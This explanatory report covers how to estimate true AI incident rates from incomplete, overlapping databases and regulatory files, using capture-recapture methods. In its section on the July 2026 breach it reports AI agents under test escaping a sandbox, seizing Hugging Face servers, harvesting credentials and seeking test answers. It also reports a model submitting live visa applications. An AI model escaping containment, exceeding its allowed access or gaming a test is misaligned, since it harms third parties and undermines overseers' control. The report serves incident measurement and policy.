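# Estimating true AI incident rates from overlapping, incomplete incident databases

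## Recorded incidents, true incidents and incident rates

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to actual harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and police arresting the wrong man because software matched his face to a photograph. Public databases, regulators and companies each record only some of these events. Ecologists counting fish and epidemiologists counting cases of a disease face the same problem, and their methods can be used to estimate a total from several incomplete lists.

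Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, reports 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), up from 233 in 2024. Editors build this archive from public submissions. The number of entries depends on how dangerous AI is, how much people use it and how often someone records the harm, so the 55% increase does not mean that AI became 55% more harmful.

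### The basic terms

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, classifies an event as an incident if it causes actual harm and as a hazard if the harm is only potential. A self-driving car injuring a pedestrian is an incident, while the same car running a red light at an empty junction is a hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes its news tracker (AIM), lists the harms that count: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

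Databases define incidents differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares AIID and AIM and notes that AIID's definition includes "near harm" as well as alleged harm. AIM files hazards separately, and when the paper was written it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Hazards made up more than a third of the combined total, so using that total as a number of harms would have overstated it.

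A *list* is any source that records incidents, whether a public database, a regulator's file or a company's disclosures. The *coverage* of a list is the share of true incidents that it records, and incidents on no list are *unseen*. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *incident rate* is the number of true incidents divided by exposure.

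A recorded rate can be far below the true rate, as an example from medicine shows. Health authorities track acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, in children because polio can cause it. In one Italian region, routine telephone surveillance recorded 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, below the World Health Organization's target of 1. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared the surveillance data with hospital discharge records and estimated the true rate at 3.84. By that estimate, surveillance captured about 14% of cases, or one in seven.

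### Three quantities inside one count

Mengesha and colleagues name the quantities that a raw count runs together. Written as a product, they give an identity on which everything later depends:

**recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded**

The product of the first two terms is the number of true incidents, and the third term is the list's coverage. The identity is true by definition if every entry is a real incident and appears only once, but neither condition can be assumed. In May 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave the label "AI incident" to news that a Brazilian bank and Google had launched a tool to block fraudulent phone calls. Entries like this have to be removed before the identity is applied.

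Here is an invented example of a chatbot over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| True incidents per million conversations | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
| True incidents | 2,000 | 3,000 | × 1.5 |
| Coverage | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 120 | × 3 |

The count triples even though the chatbot becomes 40% safer per conversation, and 1,000 more people are harmed in the second year than in the first.

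In this example, correcting for exposure alone gives the wrong trend. Recorded incidents per million conversations rise from 0.40 to 0.48, so an analyst who divided the published incident count by the published number of conversations would report a 20% increase in the rate. The true rate fell by 40%, but the recorded rate rose because coverage doubled. Calculating a rate requires an exposure figure, but without some estimate of coverage, even the direction of the trend can be wrong.

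The repair does work when coverage stays the same. The ratio of two years' counts is the product of the ratios of exposure, rate and coverage (3 = 2.5 × 0.6 × 2 above). If coverage is the same in both years, its ratio is 1 and has no effect, however low the coverage is. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to levels. Their clearest case is automated vehicles in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator. Reports of crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, a factor of 1.9. Estimated mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is a rough reconstruction from industry figures, and the fall describes the true rate only if companies reported about the same share of crashes in both years. That assumption is at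 least reasonable, since the law requires them to report.

It is much less reasonable for lists that depend on journalists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, describes two pressures on AIID's coverage. Growing public attention to AI brings in more reports as use also grows, so the count rises with usage even if the harm has not changed. Meanwhile, each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, so reporters are less likely to cover another case of a familiar kind. The study offers only a suspicion that the second effect heavily outweighs the first, and nobody can check this from the count alone.

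Other indicators do not settle whether AI incidents are becoming more common. The OECD says on its tracker's front page that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the volume of AI news partly corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, but it does not give an incident rate, because the number of articles does not measure how many people are exposed to possible harm. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders instead of relying on press coverage. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's count rose by half. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents grew from 30% to 50%. The survey may also miss harms to customers that companies never learn about.

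### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Coverage can be very low even when nobody hides incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel of six successive filters. They give no numbers for the filters, so the pass rates in this table are invented. Each rate applies to the incidents that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Left of 10,000 |
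|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that someone can notice | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 50% | 3,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 70% | 2,100 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 30% | 630 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 315 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 252 |

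Most of these rates look unremarkable individually, but together they leave only 2.5% of incidents in the database. Even if 90% of incidents passed each filter, the database would include only 53% of them. Because the rates multiply, a change at one filter changes the number of entries proportionally. For example, a new law that raised disclosure from 30% to 60% would double the entries to 504, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

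The 30% for disclosure may be too high where the victims are private individuals. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a US consumer-complaints organisation). If the same rate held for scams that use AI-generated video, there would be about twenty victims for every complaint.

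Harms are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by an AI system, and when the person harmed is well-resourced, speaks English and complains. Harms in regulated industries are also more likely to be recorded. A fatal crash of an automated vehicle is the standard example. Bias that comes to light through a lawsuit or an academic audit is less likely to be recorded, because it often isn't attributed to an AI system or disclosed. Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

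Researchers who work with the databases describe the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or dependency on a chatbot rarely produces a discrete event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, states that media-based databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world.

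Uneven filtering distorts comparisons between types of incident as well as the total. Suppose a crash passes each filter 95% of the time and a subtler harm passes at the rates in the table above. If each happens 10,000 times, the database will show about 7,350 crashes and 252 cases of the subtler harm. Crashes would then appear about 29 times as common, even though the two are equally frequent.

Epidemiologists use a very similar picture, called a surveillance pyramid, and try to estimate its numbers. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* estimates the probability *x* that a case moves up from one level of the pyramid to the next, then multiplies by 1/*x* to correct for the loss. For the invented funnel, the combined multiplier is about 40. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* separates under-ascertainment, when a sick person never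 contacts a doctor, from under-reporting, when the person does but the doctor misdiagnoses the illness or the case never reaches the surveillance body. The distinction applies fairly well to AI, where a duty to report can help with harm that a company already knows about, but not with harm that nobody has noticed or connected with an AI system.

### Which incidents, exactly?

The number of AI incidents in a year is undefined until someone specifies what belongs in the total, including what counts as a single incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a coordinated malware campaign one record however many victims it had, and states that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are. One AIM entry from May 2026 covers the treatment of gig workers in nine countries, which could be counted as one incident or many thousands.

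Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. If one accepts near misses and another does not, a near miss recorded only in the first will look just like an incident that the second failed to catch. Any method that uses such gaps to estimate unseen incidents will then infer some that do not exist. The problem persists even in aviation, which has long experience of recording accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges aviation-accident records from many countries, observes that the coverage of each established database depends on its jurisdiction, reporting mandate and threshold of seriousness, so none matches the population of events it is supposed to describe. Other agencies, using their own definitions, collect the departures and flight hours needed as the denominator of an incident rate.

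Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin with a question for the analyst to complete: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines what to count. One of their own questions, lightly edited, is: among people whom US state or local police arrest on a lead from facial-recognition software, how many are wrongfully arrested because of a misidentification, per calendar year?

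The sentence excludes arrests by federal agents, cases in which officers stop and question a man but do not arrest him, and wrongful arrests that followed a correct match. An analyst who wanted to count those cases could write a different question and would get a different number.

It also shows how little can be learned from the available lists. For 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two such arrests. A search of AIID for the same year found six matching entries, which represented between 15 and 71 arrests because one entry can describe several cases. Exposure was even harder to estimate, since no one counts the searches that state and local police run. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of jurisdictions that use the technology, which they estimated at 27% for 2024 by extrapolating from data that end in 2020. This is a weak substitute because a town that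 runs one search a year counts as much as a city that runs thousands, and because the question was about arrests, not jurisdictions. They declined to say whether the rate was rising or falling. They could have answered a vaguer question, but the answer would have been less meaningful.

### The idea of capture-recapture

Once the population is fixed, the overlap between lists can be used to estimate how many incidents all of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting a second catch a week later. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. With incidents, each list is a catch, and an entry that also appears on a second list is a marked fish. The fewer entries two long lists share, the more incidents both have probably missed. *Prevalence of amyotrophic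 lateral sclerosis in the United States* describes an analysis in which three data sources had found 15,927 people with the disease, and their overlaps implied another 12,578 whom all three had missed. The method assumes that the second list, like the second catch, is a fair sample of the whole population. Databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap heavily however much they miss, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, because no database could have recorded them.

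## How an event gets into each public list

Two lists can serve as independent samples only if incidents reach them by different routes. The three main public trackers all depend heavily on published news. Legally required company reports to authorities provide a different route for some incidents, but the authorities keep most of those reports confidential.

### AIID: submissions and editors

When someone submits a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), the editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Most of the top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The editors work from published documents, usually news articles, though they can also base an entry on an official source. In September 2026, the newest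 incident on AIID's front page was based on a Californian district attorney's press release about a police officer who had used police databases to track romantic rivals.

AIID accepts near misses such as Uber's driverless cars running red lights (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). If a risk has not yet produced any event, editors file it separately as an "issue".

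AIID incidents vary widely in how much harm each one covers. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, and authorities took children into foster care. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for every family. A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of users, and the editors have proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident. Some crashes have their own entries, while others share one because the investigators' report gives no details that would distinguish them.

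Incidents can also enter AIID years late. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local television station had reported in October 2022. An analyst comparing AIID's 2022 incidents with another list in 2023 would have counted this one as missing from AIID. So the number of entries added in a year differs from the number of incidents that happened that year.

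In September 2026, the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report (a source document attached to an incident) was number 7977. These are identifiers, not counts, but they suggest that the database holds at most about 1,700 incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues put the total at a little over 750.

### AIAAIC: a similar method with a wider scope

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Wei and Heim describe both its repository and AIID as systems in which volunteers submit alleged incidents, the organisers filter them, and the public can read the result. AIAAIC's name indicates a wider scope than AIID's, since a controversy need not involve demonstrated harm and an automated system need not use AI.

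*Whose Risks Count?* merged records of the same incident and found 2,872 distinct incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 in AIID and AIAAIC combined. If AIID gives each incident one number, it contains at most 1,697 of these, so AIAAIC must contain at least 1,175 that AIID lacks. Some of those are incidents that AIID's contributors missed. Others may be controversies that AIID's editors would have rejected, but the totals alone don't show how many belong to each group.

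### AIM: automatic sorting of the news

AIM relies on software where the other two rely on submissions and editors. The OECD describes a daily process with these steps:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that carry an AI-related tag such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
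2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models also sort the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new record.

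This process can miss a harm at the first step if no outlet that Event Registry follows reports it, or if the coverage doesn't mention AI. An article about a family wrongly refused a benefit might never reach the classifier if the journalist did not know that an algorithm made the decision. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

Each AIM record is a cluster of news articles, so one incident can produce several records. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. News of a lawsuit filed six months after a chatbot harmed someone could easily produce a second record. By contrast, *Whose Risks Count?* follows AIID's practice of treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

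AIM's size is uncertain because the OECD describes its output both as around 10 incidents and hazards a day and as an average of 30, which would come to about 3,700 or 11,000 a year. The OECD has used the current process only since November 2024. It is relabelling older records, which came from a different machine-learning method, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the change of method.

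*Whose Risks Count?* checked AIM's records for actual harm and a contribution by an AI system, then merged duplicates. This added 6,129 incidents to the 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC. AIM had listed 9,218 incidents earlier in the year, but the difference combines false alarms, repeated records and incidents that AIID or AIAAIC already had, so it is not an error rate.

### Labour incidents in two trackers

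Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and AIID in August 2024 for incidents affecting workers. AIM's filter for such incidents returned 600 in the United States since January 2023, with 6,744 news reports attached. AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", and judged 57 of the 126 matching incidents to be labour-related.

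AIM therefore had more than ten times as many labour incidents, even though its figure covered one country and nineteen months while AIID's covered every country and year. Much of the gap could come from definitions, so it doesn't show that AIID missed at least nine in ten incidents. AIM marked 35% of its 600 as future threats, which leaves about 390. It also counted people who build AI systems as "workers", along with people whose jobs AI affects. Many of the incidents were in arts and entertainment. Ledford suspects that news-based trackers overrepresent this sector, and gives the heavily covered Hollywood strikes as an example.

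Ledford applied a narrower definition to AIID, leaving out speculative harms, most deepfakes, and hiring and firing within AI companies. All six incidents that matched the search term "scheduling" qualified, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did.

Ledford did not match individual records across the trackers, so the study does not give an overlap. To estimate unseen labour incidents from these two sets, a researcher would first have to apply one definition to both, because a screenwriter's fear of future replacement could count in AIM's set but not in AIID's.

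### Why companies and governments rarely contribute

Companies know the most about how their systems fail, and AIID's founder expected them to become major contributors, but they have not. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames product liability. A careful internal account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but that person's lawyers may be able to obtain it through the courts and use it against the company. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without labelling them as harm. McGregor thinks governments face a related problem, because a public record of harms could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. He therefore advises governments to start with security incidents, where official reporting is better established.

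A legal duty to report can overcome some of this reluctance, as the US road-safety regulator's Standing General Order (SGO) already does for certain vehicle crashes. Reporting duties that cover AI more generally are newer, and most have much higher thresholds.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national market surveillance authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

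The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is close to the OECD's list of harms but sets a higher bar for severity. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that providers of high-risk systems send their required reports to the authorities, not to the public.

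Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but Article 73 is less settled. *Frontier AI models gone rogue*, a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the first major amendment to the Act came into force in the summer of 2026. The amendment was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so authorities have probably received few Article 73 reports so far.

China has a different kind of reporting duty. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 regulation that requires generative AI providers to report "illegal content" to the government. These reports would reflect what the Chinese state prohibits, and many might involve no harm in the sense used here.

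### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents". According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, all three laws define the term identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

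Nearly all the everyday harms recorded in AIID fall outside these laws. For example, one of AIID's September 2026 entries describes an AI note-taker that added false drug use to a patient's medical record, and this would not qualify for reporting. When an incident does qualify, the report needs to include little more than the incident's date and a short summary.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the trade publication Forkast. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's reporting duty is due to begin in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws, particularly Illinois's, for restricting how far an agency can share what it learns about companies' internal use of models.

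None of the three laws is designed to catch harm from a model downloaded and run privately, where the developer may never see what happens. Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to New York's rules in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, calling for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents.

### The US federal process

The federal government began demanding incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department form. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, stated that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". The statement did not define an incident or, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, name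 an enforcement mechanism or penalty. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put the Pentagon official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The next day, the federal standards agency NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses the term "control incident" for serious behaviour that nobody asked the agent for and that breaks its operator's restrictions or weakens the operator's supervision. It also defines a near miss and asks companies to notify the government.

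A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, although the State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Under the OECD's definitions, they might be a hazard, or neither an incident nor a hazard. A future federal file of control incidents would therefore include events that a list of harms should exclude, and would omit most harms that occur when a system works as its operator intended.

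The process was still unfinished in November. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 12 November meeting about how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software vendor Emergent and a weaker source, says that the proposed relief is for AI companies and that work on a standard reporting protocol continues. If the relief covers only infrastructure operators, it does not reduce the reluctance that McGregor describes among AI developers.

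Congress is considering a more formal route. H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define the range of incident terms and set a path towards federal reporting.

### One breach measured against several thresholds

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI's researchers had switched off some safeguards and placed the agents in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and went looking for the answers to the test. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) describes how they took over a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

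Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence in its own logs on the weekend of 18 July and notified Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The breach meets the OECD's definition of an incident if the damage to Hugging Face's systems counts as harm to property. It meets AIID's looser definition fairly easily. Arnold and Llerena write that it imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing company Apollo Research, also says in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that it caused real-world harm.

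The state laws are another matter. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena take its conditions one at a time:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means, and public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide it.
- The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
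- It is hardest to show that the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, given the limited damage.

California's officials reached the same practical result. They said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. A complete and accurate file of SB 53 reports could therefore omit one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

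OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, but it is less clear whether it had to. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, questions whether the AI Act covers an intrusion during testing when one of the models was not yet on the market. Data-protection law is clearer. HSF Kramer says UK and EU rules on reporting personal data breaches apply in the same way when the attacker is not human. But reporting a data breach would not by itself put the event on a list of AI incidents.

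The agents' actions also closely match the federal definition of a control incident, because OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and had not told them to attack anyone. But the guidance appeared three months later and would only have recommended a report.

A tracker could count the breach twice because the two companies announced it at different times. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, one day too late for AIM to add articles about it to the same event. "Platform hacked by unknown agent" and "OpenAI's models hacked platform" could then become two incidents, unless the later check for similar summaries merged them.

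The order of events also affects whether these sources are independent. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, so the press coverage, OpenAI's statement and the EU notification all depended at least partly on one victim noticing the intrusion and announcing it. If Hugging Face had stayed silent, the breach might not have appeared in any of them.

### Which pairs could be independent

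Any two of AIID, AIAAIC and AIM are unlikely to be independent, because the same article can feed all three. *The Agent Incident Registry* also draws on public sources for its catalogue of agent failures. Official files can depend on one another too. A company that notices an incident and has a cautious legal department may report it in both Brussels and Sacramento, and an incident the company never notices will be missing from both files.

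The more promising pairs combine a news-based tracker with a regulator's file, because news coverage depends on journalists' interest while reporting to a regulator depends on a legal threshold. The two lists are still only partly independent, since a company that has to tell a regulator may also decide to tell the public. For most of these pairs, only officials with access to the confidential file could match the records and count the overlap. The SGO is the main exception because the regulator publishes its crash reports.

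| List | What triggers a record | Scope | Public access | Shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A submission that editors accept | Alleged harms and near misses, worldwide | Open | News, official statements and company disclosures; much in common with AIAAIC and AIM |
| AIAAIC | A submission that organisers accept | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Open | Much in common with AIID and AIM |
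| AIM | News that language models label as an incident or hazard | Harms and hazards in the news, worldwide | Open | News through Event Registry; much in common with AIID and AIAAIC |
| EU AI Act, Articles 73 and 55 | A provider identifies a serious incident | High-risk systems; general-purpose models with systemic risk | Confidential | The company's own detection, shared with US reports |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A developer identifies a critical safety incident | Frontier models; severe harm or dangerous deception | Confidential in California, with anonymised summaries from 2027; New York's duty begins in 2027 | The company's own detection, shared with EU and federal reports |
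| US federal process | A company discloses an incident; threshold not settled | Advanced models, including control incidents without outside harm | No public register | The company's own detection; public disclosures also feed the news |
| SGO | A crash that meets the regulator's criteria | Vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, US | Open, with some details withheld | Company crash data; news covers some of the same crashes |

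## Estimating the unseen events from two lists

Suppose an analyst has a news-based tracker (list A) and a regulator's file (list B). The analyst can test A's coverage by counting how many of B's incidents also appear on A. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A should contain about the same share of B's incidents as of all incidents.

Here is an invented example. List A has 390 incidents, list B has 290, and 60 are on both. A therefore contains 60 of B's 290 incidents, or 20.7%. If those 390 incidents are 20.7% of the total, the total is about 1,885. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the unknown total, the reasoning is:

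**m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m**

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Petersen studied Danish plaice in the 1890s and Lincoln studied American waterfowl in 1930, but *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* traces the idea back to at least 1787. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) applied a variant to overlapping online collections of cause-and-effect statements. It estimated a total of about 293,000 causes and effects, of which the collections held about 6%.

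The same answer comes from sorting the incidents by the lists they appear on:

| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 330 |
| Not on list A | 230 | unseen |

The two lists hold 60 + 330 + 230 = 620 distinct incidents. Among those on A, the odds of being on B are 60 to 330. If the lists are independent, the odds are the same among incidents that are not on A. Since 230 of those are on B, another 230 × 330 / 60 = 1,265 should be on neither list, which gives an estimated total of 620 + 1,265 = 1,885. The estimator assumes that the odds ratio between the lists, which is one set of odds divided by the other, equals 1.

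The estimate also gives each list's coverage. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* divides the number of cases on a list by the estimated total. Here, coverage is 20.7% for A, 15.4% for B and 33% for the two combined, so about two-thirds of incidents are on neither list.

### Chapman's correction and the trouble with small overlaps

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Suppose lists of the same lengths shared only 5 incidents, which would put the total at 22,620. One match fewer would raise it by 5,655, to 28,275, while one match more would lower it by only 3,770, to 18,850. Chance errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

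**N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

For the main example this gives 391 × 291 / 61 − 1, or about 1,864 events, of which 1,244 are unseen. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2023) compared the two formulas on simulated populations. For a population of 100, with one list covering half the members and the other a fifth, the Lincoln-Petersen estimates averaged 105.3 over 20,000 runs and Chapman's averaged 100.1.

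Chapman's formula also needs a reasonable overlap between the lists. His condition is that the overlap expected by chance, n1 × n2 / N, should exceed the natural logarithm of N. For a population of about 1,900 the logarithm is 7.5, so an expected overlap of 60 easily meets the condition. Zult and colleagues tested lists that broke it, each catching about 15 members of a population of 100, and the formula's estimates averaged 92.3, below the true 100.

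The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately:

**(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]**

In the example, the variance is about 37,430. The standard error is its square root, 193. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1,864, from 1,485 to 2,243.

That interval is symmetric even though the errors are skewed, since an unlucky small overlap can push the estimate up a very long way. *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments* (Rivest and Yauck, 2023) cites earlier work showing that such standard intervals contain the true total less often than they should. A better one, the transformed logit interval, adds 0.5 to each of the three observed counts, builds a symmetric interval around the logarithm of the unseen number, and converts back. For an ant colony in which researchers had found 642 ants, only 7 of them twice, the standard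 interval was 3,470 to 15,316 and the logit interval was 5,116 to 20,291. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) also prefers a logit-based interval to accompany Chapman's estimate.

The next table keeps the lists at 390 and 290 incidents and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap | Distinct incidents | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman | Standard 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
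|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 620 | 1,885 | 1,864 | 1,485 to 2,243 | 1,545 to 2,333 |
| 5 | 675 | 22,620 | about 18,960 | 5,200 to 32,800 | 9,200 to 47,500 |
| 0 | 680 | infinite | 113,780 | below zero to 271,000 | 14,800 to 3.6 million |

With an overlap of 5, the upper end of the logit interval is about five times the lower end. With no overlap, Chapman's formula gives a number that depends only on the lengths of the lists and is useless as an estimate. The analyst can conclude that the total is probably large, or that the lists cover different things. In *Data quality in population-based cancer registration*, Seddon and Williams (1997) encountered the second problem when they compared pathology reports with death certificates in north-west England. The method failed for testicular cancer because pathology was effectively the only source.

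### Five assumptions

The calculation takes a minute. Whether it means anything depends on five assumptions:

1. The population and period are fixed. Both lists must aim at the same incidents, such as those that injured someone in the United States in 2025.
2. The analyst matches records correctly. A missed match shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate, while a false match lowers it.
3. Every record is a true member of the population.
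4. The lists are independent, so being on one does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. Trackers that draw on the same newspapers violate this.
5. On at least one list, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The fifth condition, that a list is equally likely to record every kind of incident, has to hold for only one of the two lists. If list A records 20.7% of every kind of incident, list B could consist entirely of car crashes and A would still contain about 20.7% of those crashes. But public AI trackers and regulators' files both favour sudden, serious harms, so it is doubtful that either meets the condition.

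False records inflate the estimated total by more than their own number. *Using population register data and capture-recapture models to estimate over-coverage in Sweden* describes false records in national population registers, which still list people who have died or moved abroad. In AI incident databases, the false records are hazards, product announcements and events that involved no AI. If 40 of the incidents found only on list A are false, removing them leaves A with 350 entries and lowers the estimated total from 1,885 to 1,692. Each false record had added almost five incidents to the total, one for itself and nearly four for unseen incidents that never happened.

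Independence cannot be tested with only two lists. They give three counts (60, 330 and 230), and the model has three unknowns (the total and the coverage of each list), so it fits any data perfectly. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* could argue only that independence was plausible, since different organisations had produced its two lists. It could do more about unequal chances of being recorded, by comparing the lists by age, sex, season, place and region of death, and making separate estimates for groups where the lists differed.

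### Incidents that arrive late

For fish, a fixed population means that none are born, die or swim away between the two catches. Past events meet this condition more easily. The French study treats it as met because its population consisted of people who had already died, and the set of AI incidents that happened in 2025 is likewise fixed. The difficulty is working out which records belong to 2025 and how long to wait for them to be added.

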